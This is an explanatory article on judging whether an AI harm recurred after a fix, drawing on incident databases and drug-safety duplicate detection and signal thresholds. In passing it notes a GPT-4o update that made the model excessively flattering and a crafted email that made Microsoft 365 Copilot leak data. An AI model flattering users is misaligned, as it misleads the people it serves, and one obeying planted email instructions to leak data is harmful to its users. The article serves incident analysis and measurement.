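# What counts as sufficient evidence that an AI harm recurred

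## What has to be shown before a harm counts as having recurred?

After an AI system harms someone, the company behind it usually makes a change, such as retraining the model, adding a filter, updating the software or altering a procedure. A change meant to stop a particular failure is a fix, and a recurrence is a new event that the same failure causes after the fix is in place. Companies, regulators, courts and the people who run incident databases have to judge whether a later event was a recurrence, mostly from incomplete accounts such as a news story, a complaint or, occasionally, a log.

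There is no agreed rule for deciding when an AI harm has recurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved whether repeats of one failure should count as one incident or many. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several harms, and the EU AI Act uses the same phrase for serious incidents. Neither definition settles when two incidents are the same failure.

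Showing that an AI harm recurred requires evidence for four claims. The first is that there was a new event, not just a new report of an old one. The second is that an AI system contributed to it. The third is that it came from the same failure mode, meaning a specific way of going wrong, defined by its cause as well as its result. The fourth is that the fix was already in place where the event happened. Each claim needs its own evidence, because good evidence for one can fail to support the others.

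### A chatbot and six reports

An imaginary shop accepts returns for 30 days. In February its support chatbot tells three customers that they have 90 days. They send their goods back too late and lose the money. The shop's engineers read the chats and find the cause. The chatbot's model learned an old 90-day policy from its training examples and answers from those instead of checking the current policy page. On 1 March the engineers install a fix that fetches the policy page and adds it to the model's input whenever a message contains the word "refund". The shop receives six reports over the next three months.

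- A newspaper runs a story about one of the three February customers.
- A fourth customer complains, in mid-March, about a chat that took place on 20 February.
- A customer asks in April whether she can "send this back and get my money". The word "refund" never appears, so the software fetches nothing, and the chatbot says 90 days.
- Another customer does write "refund" and the policy page arrives as intended. But the tool that supplies order dates has hit its usage limit. The chatbot cannot see that his order is 40 days old, gives generic advice to post the goods back, and he loses his money.
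- The shop's telephone assistant, a separate product trained on the same old examples, tells a caller 90 days. Nobody installed the fix there.
- A customer writes in late May that the chatbot misled him about returns in early April. The shop deletes chats after 30 days, so its records show that he used the chatbot but not what it told him.

| Report | New event? | AI contributed? | Same failure mode? | Fix in place there? | Loose standard | Strict standard |
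|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper story | no | yes | yes | no | not counted | not counted |
| Late complaint about February | yes | yes | yes | no | not counted | not counted |
| "Send this back" | yes | yes | yes | yes | recurrence | recurrence |
| Missing order date | yes | yes | no | yes | recurrence | not counted |
| Telephone assistant | yes | yes | yes | no | recurrence | not counted |
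| Complaint without logs | yes | probably | unknown | yes | recurrence | not counted |

Counting every report after 1 March gives six. A loose standard accepts broad resemblance, which here means any event after that date in which one of the shop's AI assistants cost a customer money through wrong advice on returns. Four events meet it. A strict standard requires proof that the system, cause and harm all match, and only one event meets it. All three counts use the same six reports, so they differ only because the rules differ.

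### What each claim takes to prove

A new report is not enough to show that an event is new, because reports far outnumber events. When Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, that public collection held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, or about four reports for each incident. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate records of failures and vulnerabilities in AI agents (systems that act through tools on a user's behalf) and had 487 left after merging 115 duplicates. Lawsuits, recalls and regulators' notices can further inflate a count of recurrences because they tend to arrive late, often after a fix. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to attach such documents to the original event.

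To decide whether the AI system contributed, Atherton and McGregor apply a but-for test, which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. If a human clerk had quoted the 90 days, the customer would have been just as unhappy, but it would not have been an AI incident. The test is deliberately easy to meet, and the guide warns editors that meeting it does not prove a technical defect. Recording what the system did also helps. Kumar and colleagues separate the 380 records in which an agent itself acted from 36 in which a person acted on its output and 69 in which the AI system was the target. The shop's case belongs with the 36, since the customers posted the goods themselves. If the chatbot issued refunds on its own in a later event, that would look like a different failure.

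The hard part is showing that two events share a failure mode. Paeth and colleagues point out that a fixed AI system can harm many people in nearly the same way, and that reports often lack the technical details needed to tell those events apart. They mention crashes involving the same vehicle models, where one car braked unexpectedly on a highway and another misidentified a stop sign. Someone who codes only the vehicle and the injury will group these crashes together.

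Separating them would take the records that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) asks for: activity logs, the exact model and system version, and a log of changes to each version. In one of its examples, which is very close to the missing order date above, a support agent cannot reach a customer's order history because of a usage limit, so it gives generic advice instead. A log would show the failed request, while the customer's complaint would show only the bad advice. Public incident databases do not hold such logs because they draw on news articles and voluntary submissions.

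Even full access may not be enough to establish what caused a harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. According to Ezell and colleagues, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. If the developer cannot identify the original cause, nobody can strictly prove that a later event shares it.

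The date a fix was announced is weak evidence of when it took effect, because an update can reach some users weeks before others and never reach a sister product, as happened with the telephone assistant. The investigator needs to know which version was running at the place and time of the harm. Some harms also have no clear date. Paeth and colleagues cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm helped to wrongly accuse families of fraud. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm to the families ended. In a case like that, there may be no definite period that counts as "after the fix".

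### False links and missed links

The answer can be wrong in two ways. A false link is an unrelated later event counted as a recurrence, and a missed link is a true recurrence recorded as something new or left out of the count.

Suppose that, in the imaginary shop, the customer without logs also avoided the word "refund" and hit the original error. Then there were two true recurrences. Under the loose standard, both are counted, but so are two false links, the missing order date and the telephone assistant. The strict standard avoids false links but misses one true recurrence.

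For some pairs of events, no rule can classify both correctly. If the shop had also deleted the chat with the missing order date, it would hold two complaints about bad advice on returns that were identical on paper, though only one was a recurrence. Any rule would have to treat them alike, either accepting both and counting a false recurrence or rejecting both and missing a real one. Unless the evidence changes, reducing one error therefore usually increases the other.

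Better evidence can reduce both. If the shop had kept its chats for 90 days, it could have sorted the two complaints correctly. Keeping chats longer takes more storage and reduces privacy, and companies set limits. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected violations of its usage policies.

When the evidence leaves it unclear whether two records describe the same incident, someone has to choose whether to risk a missed merge or a wrong one. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three incident databases under instructions to keep records apart when in doubt, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". That rule seems right for a catalogue of incidents, but it is riskier for counting recurrences, because a leftover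 duplicate dated after the fix looks just like a new failure. A wrong merge can also distort the count by hiding a real recurrence.

Investigators can also leave a case unresolved. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep the report and ask for review when a case is unclear, rather than guess. This is honest about the individual case, but anyone who publishes a total must still decide how to count the unresolved ones. Totals also miss events that nobody reported, which no linking rule can recover. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that AI harms are so underreported that even a database that counts some incidents twice probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

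### Did the harm return, did the failure mode survive, or did the rate fall?

People who argue about whether a failure "came back" are often asking different questions. One may be asking whether the harm happened again, whatever the cause, another whether the failure mode survived the fix, and a third whether the fix made the failure rarer.

Either of these can easily occur without the other. The customer with the missing order date suffered the old harm from a new cause. A failure mode can also be shown to exist when it has hurt nobody. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstrated failure rather than a realised harm, because no source documented a harmed customer. Of the 285 records in their registry that came from security disclosures or research demonstrations, only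 five involved actual harm.

As for the rate, engineers in other fields expect a fix to be partial. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Growth Management* (2011), a handbook for weapons development, says that a corrective action "will rarely totally eliminate" the failure rate of the mode it addresses. The handbook measures success with a fix effectiveness factor, the fraction by which the fix lowers that rate:

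fix effectiveness = 1 − (failure rate after the fix ÷ failure rate before it)

A reduction factor of 0.70 leaves 30% of the original rate. On this view, a single recurrence proves that the failure mode survived, but it is very little evidence of how well the fix worked.

To work out a rate, one needs the exposure: the amount of use in which the failure could have happened. Say the chatbot handled 1,000 conversations about returns before the fix and 5,000 after it. Four customers lost money to the original error beforehand, including the one who complained late, and two afterwards. The rate fell from 4 per 1,000 to 0.4 per 1,000, a fix effectiveness of 0.90. (The strict count of one would make it 0.95 and the loose count of four 0.80, and the loose figure also includes a telephone call that is not among the 5,000 chats.)

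The result depends on which conversations count as exposure. Suppose that customers never used the word "refund" in 500 of the 5,000 later conversations, and that both true recurrences were among those 500. The rate in that group is 4 per 1,000, the same as the old rate. The fix worked completely for customers who used the word and did nothing for the rest, but the overall figure of 0.90 doesn't show this difference.

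A period without failures also has to be judged against how much the system was used. At 0.4 failures per 1,000 conversations, there is about a two-in-three chance of seeing none in the next 1,000, so a month without failures would not show that the failure mode had gone. Growth in use can also outweigh a fall in the failure rate. If the shop's traffic rose twentyfold while the rate fell by 90%, twice as many customers would lose money as before. Outsiders can rarely do this arithmetic for real AI systems. Kumar and colleagues say that their registry has no figures for how much people use the systems in it, and so cannot support estimates of failure rates or of how well controls work.

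### Who needs which answer

A customer who has lost money mainly wants to know whether the harm is still happening, and the missing order date hurt him as much as the original bug would have. The engineer needs to know whether the old failure mode survived, because wrongly linking a new incident to it would send her to repair a part that works. A researcher comparing fixes across companies needs rates, and can tolerate some wrong links if the direction and rough size of the resulting error are known. For a regulator, broad resemblance may be reason enough to ask a company for its logs, but a finding that the company's fix failed should rest on a demonstrated common cause.

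American courts already use two thresholds for how similar earlier accidents must be, depending on what the evidence is meant to prove. The Tenth Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, ruled on a lawsuit over a Pilatus PC-12 aircraft that crashed at sea after its engine failed. The plaintiffs had shown the jury company documents about other engine shutdowns in flight. The president of Pilatus had written that to the rest of the world the crash was "just another instance" of such a shutdown. The court held that the trial judge should have excluded this evidence because none of the other shutdowns involved a cause that the plaintiffs alleged, such as a broken turbine blade, so they could not help prove the defect. But the court also said that less similarity is required when a party uses earlier accidents to show that a manufacturer had notice of a possible defect. Arkansas courts apply the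 same rule.

If the threshold varies with the purpose, counts stop being comparable and everyone can pick the standard that suits them. The shop could announce one recurrence and its critics four, without either misstating a fact. A single threshold would end that dispute, but it would also leave the regulator waiting for proof she does not yet need, or the engineer investigating cases that only resemble the original. A remedy with fewer drawbacks is to publish the standard next to the count, along with the number of cases that nobody could resolve.

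## When are two reports about the same event?

A later report can show a recurrence only if it describes a new event. Drug regulators have to tell duplicate reports from new events on a much larger scale than anyone who tracks AI harms, and they have measured how often their methods make mistakes.

Suppose a patient's liver fails after she takes a new heart drug. She and her doctor each report it to the national regulator. The doctor also tells the manufacturer, which must by law file its own report. The patient was taking a second drug that might have caused the failure, so its maker files a report too. A month later the doctor sends in a biopsy result, and a clerk enters it as a new case. Then the doctor publishes the case in a journal, where other companies that sell the heart drug find it and file more reports. There are now at least six reports of one liver failure. *An Evaluation of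 Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) describes most of these routes, along with one that regulators created. Since 2018 the European Medicines Agency has required some companies to monitor its database, where they find other companies' reports. They may have to send these to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), even if the FDA already has them.

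Most duplicate reports of an AI failure come from press coverage. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, fifty outlets may cover it. Some will copy a news agency's text, while others will interview the victim again and publish a different age or a corrected product name. A lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement may each lead to more stories, months or years apart.

### Weighing the agreements

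Reports of the same event often disagree on its main details, so a rule that requires all of them to match would miss most duplicates. Janiczak and colleagues at the FDA had reviewers sort 2,297 reports from the agency's adverse event database, FAERS, by hand. The reviewers found 237 sets of duplicates, of which only 39 (16%) agreed on all seven details compared. The patient's sex matched in 94% of sets and the age in 89%, but the suspect drugs matched in only 70% and the coded reactions in 29%.

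Probabilistic record linkage avoids this problem by giving each agreement a weight. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the theory in 1969. It uses two probabilities for each field, such as age: m is the chance that the field agrees when two reports are duplicates, and u is the chance that it agrees when they are unrelated.

weight for an agreement = log2(m ÷ u)

weight for a disagreement = log2((1 − m) ÷ (1 − u))

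The program adds up the weights for all the fields and marks the pair as a duplicate if the total passes a threshold. Each extra point in the total doubles the odds that the reports describe the same event.

An imaginary database of 1,000 reports has 499,500 possible pairs, of which 100 are duplicates. The program compares sex, age and drug. The FDA figures above serve as rough values of m. *A Standardized Dataset of a Spontaneous Adverse Event Reporting System* (2022) found that 54% of FAERS cases concern women and 11% give no sex. If the rest are men, two unrelated reports that give a sex will agree about 52% of the time, which is the value of u for sex. The values of u for age and drug are invented.

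| Field | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | 0.52 | +0.85 | −3.00 |
| Age in years | 0.89 | 0.02 | +5.48 | −3.16 |
| Suspect drug | 0.70 | 0.001 | +9.45 | −1.74 |

A pair that agrees on all three fields scores 15.78. Whether that is enough depends on how rare duplicates are. Here, unrelated pairs outnumber duplicates by about 5,000 to 1, so a pair needs 12.3 points to reach even odds of being a duplicate and about 15.5 to be 90% likely to be one. With the threshold at 15.5, the program flags only pairs that agree on all three fields. It flags about 59 of the 100 duplicates and five unrelated pairs that match by chance.

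In these results, the linkage method's precision, the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates, is 92%. Its recall, the share of real duplicates that it flags, is 59%. Lowering the threshold to 11.9 would also flag pairs that differ only on sex, which would add five false matches and about four real duplicates.

In a very large database, two reports with the same three agreements are still very unlikely to be duplicates. When the World Health Organization's drug safety centre tested its newest method on random pairs from 27 million drug reports, it found 2.6 true duplicates per billion pairs. At that rate, a pair with a score of 15.78 has about a one in 7,000 chance of being a duplicate. A program searching a database that large needs much more specific evidence, such as a rare drug, several matching reactions or the same exact dates.

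Adding the weights also assumes that the fields are independent, which they often are not. Two reports about a prostate cancer drug will nearly always agree on sex, so counting that agreement as extra evidence counts the drug match twice.

### How VigiBase finds duplicates

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database, which held 44 million reports in January 2026. The centre has used a linkage program called vigiMatch for more than a decade. *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* (Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues, 2026) compares vigiMatch2017, the version in routine use, with a successor, vigiMatch2025.

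Both versions compare only pairs of reports that share at least one active ingredient and one broad class of reaction. A match on something rare adds more points than a match on something common, so two reports that both name dronedarone, a heart rhythm drug, gain more points than two that both name paracetamol. The penalty for a mismatch depends only on which field differs, and missing information does not change the score. The older version adds up the weights much as in the example above, with a correction for drugs and reactions that tend to occur together.

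The centre set the program's threshold at the average score of known duplicates, after the original statistical method proved unstable and drifted upwards. If those scores are spread evenly around their average, the program will miss about half of the duplicates it was built to find.

vigiMatch2025 learns from labelled examples how much each field should count, with separate models for drugs and vaccines. It judges how rare a drug or reaction is by the reports from the same country, where the older version uses the whole world. It also picks out dates from the free text. The developers dropped the patient's outcome from the comparison, because an unlinked follow-up often exists precisely to report a new outcome. A true duplicate may therefore disagree on it.

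To measure precision, Barrett and colleagues ran each method on random pairs of reports from a frozen copy of VigiBase until it had flagged 100 pairs as duplicates, which took more than 20 billion pairs for drugs. A doctor then judged the flagged pairs. To measure recall, they used duplicates that regulators in the United States, Britain, Spain and the Netherlands had confirmed, and some of the centre's own.

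| Method | Precision | Recall across test sets |
|---|---|---|
| vigiMatch2017, drugs | 41% | 24–53% |
| vigiMatch2025, drugs | 54% | 40–86% |
| vigiMatch2025, vaccines | 92% | 80–85% |

The newer method is better, but nearly half of its flags on drug reports are still wrong. Each precision figure is based on only 100 pairs, giving a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the gain from 41% to 54% is uncertain. The recall figures may understate performance a little, because national regulators see details that never reach VigiBase, and a person using only VigiBase would miss some of the confirmed duplicates. The human judgements are also open to dispute. A second person labelled the same flagged pairs, and the two agreed only moderately well (a kappa score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

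The worst errors came from two African countries. One had 19,042 reports in VigiBase, and vigiMatch2017 flagged 42,933 pairs of them as duplicates. Keeping one report from each group would have removed 5,679 reports, or 30% of the country's total. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no duplicates. In the other country, vigiMatch2017 would have removed 860 of 4,363 reports, and none of the 15 pairs checked was a duplicate. vigiMatch2025 would have removed 286 reports in the first country, where 6 of its 15 sampled pairs were duplicates, and 120 in the second, where 13 of 15 were. These samples are too small for a precise rate, but finding no duplicates in 30 pairs would be unlikely if many of the pairs vigiMatch2017 flagged in these countries were real duplicates.

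Barrett and colleagues trace the problem to reporting patterns that differ from the global average, particularly during mass treatment campaigns. When a health programme gives similar people the same drug in the same week, their reports look alike even though each describes a different patient. An AI system that fails in the same way for thousands of users will also produce separate reports that look alike.

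### Duplicates in the American database

Nobody knows what share of FAERS reports are duplicates. Janiczak and colleagues found that 39% of the reports in their sample were, but the share in the whole database is probably lower. Their sample came from 12 safety reviews, each focused on one drug or drug class and one suspected reaction, and such reviews probably contain more duplicates. The share ranged from none of 101 reports in one review to 51 of 54 in another. The three reviews with the highest shares all concerned drugs sold in more than 30 versions, which is consistent with several manufacturers reporting the same case, but another drug with 39 versions had a share of only 42%.

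*Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* (2024) gives a much lower figure for VigiBase, 2.5% of the reports submitted from 2000 to 2010, though only half of the reports held enough information to check. The rate was higher for deaths (5%) and for cases from the published literature (11%). Published cases were also more common among duplicates in the FDA sample, making up 34% of the duplicates and 11% of the other reports. Duplicates seem to be most common for the events that attract the most attention. If the same is true of AI incidents, the failures with the most duplicate reports will also be the ones for which people most want to know whether a fix worked.

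Comparing the written accounts helps identify duplicate reports, but it is less reliable when most of the reports describe similar harms. Janiczak and colleagues used a language model to turn each account into a list of numbers, then measured how closely the lists matched. One cutoff caught 96% of duplicate pairs and wrongly flagged 6% of unrelated pairs drawn from the whole sample. When they compared only reports from the same review, which mostly concern the same drug and reaction, a slightly higher cutoff caught 92% of duplicates and wrongly flagged 30% of the other pairs. The second test better matches the work of an investigator looking for a recurrence, because nearly all the reports she compares will concern the same product and the same harm.

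In March 2026 the FDA moved its reports from FAERS to a new system, AEMS. The agency warns users that AEMS contains many duplicates, and it has been working on a way to detect them automatically. *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports*, an undated entry in the US health department's inventory of AI systems, describes a program that applies record linkage to every past and incoming report, using details drawn from the written accounts. The entry lists the program's stage as "Implementation and Assessment".

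Outside researchers often do less. *Disproportionality analysis of adverse event signals associated with seven Alzheimer's drugs* (2026) removed records that shared an identification number and kept the latest version of each case. That deals with updates to a case. It does nothing about the patient, the doctor and the manufacturer, whose reports of one reaction arrive under different case numbers. (The duplicates that remain can create or hide statistical warnings about a drug.)

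### News stories, lawsuits and recalls

Human editors at the AI Incident Database decide whether two reports are about the same event. They write a summary of each event and attach the reports to it. Before creating an incident, an editor is supposed to search the existing ones for the companies, systems, places and court cases involved, and for distinctive phrases from the source. Atherton and McGregor's rule is that later documents join the original incident, so an editor would add a regulator's later notice about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance to the existing incident instead of creating a new one.

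The rule has sensible exceptions that make counting harder. A recall notice may reveal events that nobody had recorded, and those can become new incidents. A coordinated campaign, such as a run of deepfake scams, may be recorded as one incident and a single scam within it as another, with the same article attached to both. Anyone who treats each incident as a separate event will count that scam twice.

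Dates are a bigger problem for studying recurrence. Editors use the date of the event if they can find it. Otherwise they fall back on the date of a lawsuit or recall, then the date of the first public report, and finally the article's publication date. The order is reasonable, but every fallback moves the incident later, so a failure that happened before a fix may appear to have happened after it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to explain a fallback date in a note, but a researcher who downloads only the date column won't see it. They give no figures for how often editors fail to match reports of the same event or wrongly match reports of different events.

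*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains how the OECD's automated monitor works. A news platform called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same event. OpenAI models then analyze the groups that touch on AI and identify incidents and hazards (events that could have led to harm). For each incident or hazard, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries. Another model, o3-mini, checks whether the new one belongs with any of them. If not, the monitor creates a new entry.

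Articles can be grouped with an event for only four days after it happens, and the OECD warns that anything later is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This limit is a fair compromise for following breaking news, but it is a serious defect for counting recurrences because lawsuits, recalls and investigators' findings almost always take longer than four days. The comparison with existing entries may catch some of these late stories, but the OECD gives no error rate for the grouping or the comparison.

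The comparison could also make the opposite error and merge separate events, because it groups events by similarity and two failures of the same product are often very similar. Once a product has failed more than ten times in much the same way, the right match may not be among the ten candidates given to the model. The FDA's results on reports about the same drug suggest that both errors are real risks, but a test on drug reports can't establish the error rate for AI news.

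### When a mistake crosses the date of the fix

Most linkage methods assess whether two reports describe the same event or unrelated events. An investigator looking for a recurrence has to distinguish one event reported twice from two events with the same cause, which is harder. If two reports name the same chatbot and the same bad advice, the match is strong evidence that they describe one event rather than two unrelated ones. But it is almost no help in ruling out a second failure of that chatbot, because both reports would name the chatbot and the advice in either case. In the formula, m and u are then nearly equal, so the weight is close to zero.

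Only details that would differ between two occurrences, such as the date, the place and the person harmed, help show whether two reports describe the same event. Suppose true duplicates give the same event date 90% of the time, while separate failures are equally likely on any day over six months. Two separate failures then share a date about once in 180 times. A matching date is therefore 0.9 × 180, or 162, times as likely for duplicates as for separate failures, which is worth log2(162), or 7.3 points. If a report doesn't give the date, place or victim, we can't tell whether it is a duplicate, however well it describes the failure.

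Identification numbers would be enough to tell whether many pairs of reports describe the same event, if people copied the numbers reliably. VigiBase reports sometimes include the number that another organisation gave the case, and a preliminary check by Barrett and colleagues found that about three in four links based on these numbers were correct.

Even a fairly good method will miss some late duplicates, which will then look like new failures. If companies had permanently fixed ten AI failures and each was followed by one late lawsuit, a method with 80% recall, about what vigiMatch2025 achieves on vaccines, would fail to link two of the lawsuits to the original failures. Those two fixes would then seem to have failed.

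Suppose the imaginary shop's chatbot misquotes the returns policy to one customer on 27 February and to another, in almost the same words, on 3 March, after the fix of 1 March. A program that merges similar reports too readily combines the two complaints under the earlier date, which removes the only evidence that the failure continued after the fix.

There is no reason to expect missed duplicates and wrong merges to cancel out. The number of missed duplicates depends on how much late coverage an event attracts, while the number of wrong merges depends on how alike the failures look. Wrong merges are at least partly avoidable. Janiczak and colleagues note that one report in a set of duplicates sometimes contains critical information that the others lack, and FDA reviewers combine the details when they build a case by hand. A database of AI incidents could also keep every event date that its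 reports mention, so that reviewers could check any merged record with one date before the fix and one after it.

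## How many reports does drug safety monitoring need before it acts?

Drug regulators usually start looking into a suspected side effect after three to five reports, and for some very serious reactions one is enough. With numbers that small, two undetected duplicates can determine whether anyone investigates. Regulators have tested their thresholds against side effects that later turned out to be real, so they know roughly how often a rule based on counting reports is wrong.

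The reports are spontaneous, meaning patients, doctors and pharmacists send them in when they suspect a drug has caused harm. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, held about 17.9 million cases at the end of 2025 and took in nearly 1.8 million reports that year, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That is too many for staff to read, so software checks every pairing of a drug with an adverse event and picks out the pairs that occur together more often than expected.

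### The two-by-two table

The obvious way to decide whether a drug causes fainting would be to divide the number of people who fainted by the number who took it. A database of spontaneous reports has neither number. What it does have is every other report, so the software compares shares of reports. For an imaginary heart drug, the table might look like this:

| | Reports of fainting | Reports of other events | Total |
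|---|---|---|---|
| The heart drug | a = 5 | b = 95 | 100 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 49,500 | 50,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the event's share of the drug's reports by its share of everyone else's:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 5% ÷ 1% = 5

Fainting makes up five times as large a share of reports for this drug as for the others. The ratio alone is a poor guide, because one fainting report among 20 would also give a PRR of 5. In 2001 Evans, Waller and Davis proposed a rule with three conditions, which people still use: a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table is from what we would expect if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. With N for the total number of reports, it is

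chi-squared = N(ad − bc)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For a table of this size, chance alone pushes the value above 3.84 about one time in 20, so a cutoff of 4 is slightly stricter than the usual 5% test. The heart drug scores about 16, well above the cutoff.

Evans, Waller and Davis tried the rule on 15 newly marketed drugs in Britain, and 481 pairs met it. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' disease, and 17% needed further evaluation.

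Suppose that two of the five fainting reports are duplicates. That leaves three fainting reports among 98, and the PRR drops to about 3.1 and chi-squared to about 4.2. The drug still narrowly passes. But statisticians often apply Yates's correction, which subtracts half a report from each gap between an observed and an expected count, because reports come in whole numbers and the chi-squared curve is smooth. With the correction, chi-squared is about 2.4, and the drug fails.

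People often quote the 2001 rule without saying whether it includes Yates's correction, which can change the result. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a guide to these methods, includes the correction, and with it three real reports are not enough here. Oracle's *PRR computations*, a manual page for a commercial drug safety program, describes the correction as a box that the user can tick, so two analysts could apply the rule to the same three reports and get different answers.

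### Three other scores

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses the same four numbers but divides odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d)

The reporting odds ratio for the five fainting reports is 5.2, close to the PRR, because the two ratios nearly agree whenever the event is a small part of the reports. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argues for the odds ratio on theoretical grounds. The PRR has the same form as an old measure that epidemiologists calculated from death registries, and it shares that measure's flaws. An odds ratio lets the analyst treat the reports as a case-control study, which compares people who had the event with people who did not.

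Analysts usually check whether the lower limit of the ROR's 95% confidence interval is above 1, and rarely apply a cutoff to the ROR itself. With fewer reports, the interval is wider and its lower limit is lower, so the ROR must be higher to pass.

The information component, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed for the global database, compares the observed number of reports with the number expected if drug and event were unrelated. The expected number here is 100 × 505 ÷ 50,100, or about 1.01. The usual version adds half a report to each side before taking a logarithm:

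information component = log2[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

Adding a half to both the observed and expected counts changes their ratio most when the counts are tiny. One report against an expected 0.01 gives a raw ratio of 100, but adding the halves reduces it to about 2.9. The usual threshold is a lower limit above zero for the logarithm of the adjusted ratio.

Empirical Bayes scores extend the same idea by using every drug-event pair in the database to estimate how much the ratios normally vary. Each ratio is then pulled towards that general pattern, most strongly when it rests on few reports. The usual threshold is a lower limit (called EB05) of at least 2. Calculating the score for one pair requires the two-by-two tables for all of them.

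| Measure | Usual threshold | Five reports | Three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR ≥ 2, chi-squared ≥ 4, at least 3 cases | 5.0; chi-squared 16.0, or 12.2 with Yates | 3.1; chi-squared 4.2, or 2.4 with Yates |
| ROR | lower limit > 1 | 5.2; lower limit 2.1 | 3.1; lower limit 0.99 |
| Information component | lower limit > 0 | 1.87; lower limit 0.30 | 1.24; lower limit −0.83 |
| Empirical Bayes | lower limit ≥ 2 | needs the whole database | needs the whole database |

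### What the European Medicines Agency requires

The agency uses the ROR. Its software divides the world into five regions (Europe, North America, Japan, the rest of Asia and everywhere else) and flags a drug-event pair if at least one region meets all of the following conditions, as Candore, Monzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance*, set them out:

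- the lower limit of the ROR's 95% confidence interval is above 1;
- there are at least five cases, or at least three if the drug is on the EU's list for additional monitoring;
- the event is on a list of important medical events.

The cases have to come from the same region, so five reports from five different regions would not be enough. Three real reports of fainting would not be enough either, even for a drug under additional monitoring, because the lower limit is 0.99.

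Candore, a statistician at the agency, explained in a talk that precision, the share of flags that correspond to real side effects, falls the longer a drug has been on sale, which is why some drugs have a lower minimum. Candore's slides, *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (2016), also list reports from litigation among those left out of the ratio, though reviewers still read them when they evaluate a signal. Anyone counting AI failures could treat lawsuits the same way.

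Some reports reach a reviewer regardless of the ratio. The agency keeps a list of designated medical events, which are so serious and so often caused by medicines that a single report deserves attention. It also highlights important events in which a patient died. In Candore's figures, about 15% of the pairs flagged by the list of designated events were known side effects, the same as for the ROR rule with five cases. For deaths the figure was only about 5%. People who are ill enough to need medicines often die of the illness, so a death justifies a review but is only weak evidence that the medicine caused it.

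### The threshold matters more than the formula

With five reports, the three scores that one can calculate by hand all agree. With three reports, the scores fall close to their thresholds, and a small change in method can alter the result. Even so, the choice of formula makes little difference in practice.

In *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (2015), Candore, Juhlin and colleagues ran 15 algorithms on seven databases: four belonging to companies, one national and two international. They chose 220 products, listed their known side effects, and calculated at monthly intervals which pairs of product and side effect each algorithm would have flagged. The algorithms applied different cutoffs to five basic statistics, such as a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of at least 2 or at least 3.

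No algorithm beat all the others. Performance depended heavily on the thresholds, but the choice of statistic had no appreciable effect on the performance an analyst could achieve. According to Candore's slides, an analyst can imitate all of the methods by choosing suitable thresholds for the ROR. Each formula compares the same observed count with much the same expected count, so a strict cutoff on one picks out nearly the same pairs as a strict cutoff on another.

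An analyst can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher disproportionality ratio or more reports, and requiring more reports works better. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that disproportionality correlates with the relative risk found in proper epidemiological studies, so requiring a high ratio would exclude real side effects that raise the risk only modestly.

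In a later analysis of EudraVigilance, Candore, Monzon and colleagues got 46,309 flags when they required at least three cases, and 4,577 of those flags matched side effects listed in the drugs' official product information. When they required at least five cases, they got 30,483 flags and 4,143 matches. Raising the minimum from three to five therefore removed 15,826 flags, of which 434, or fewer than 3%, matched a listed side effect.

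Even so, only about 14% of the remaining flags matched a side effect listed in the product information. The true share of real reactions is probably a bit higher, because the study counted every unlisted side effect as a false flag, and some may be real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet. The five-case rule found only 11% of the listed side effects, mainly because 80% of them had never appeared in a spontaneous report, so no formula could have found them there. It found 57% of the side effects with at least one report.

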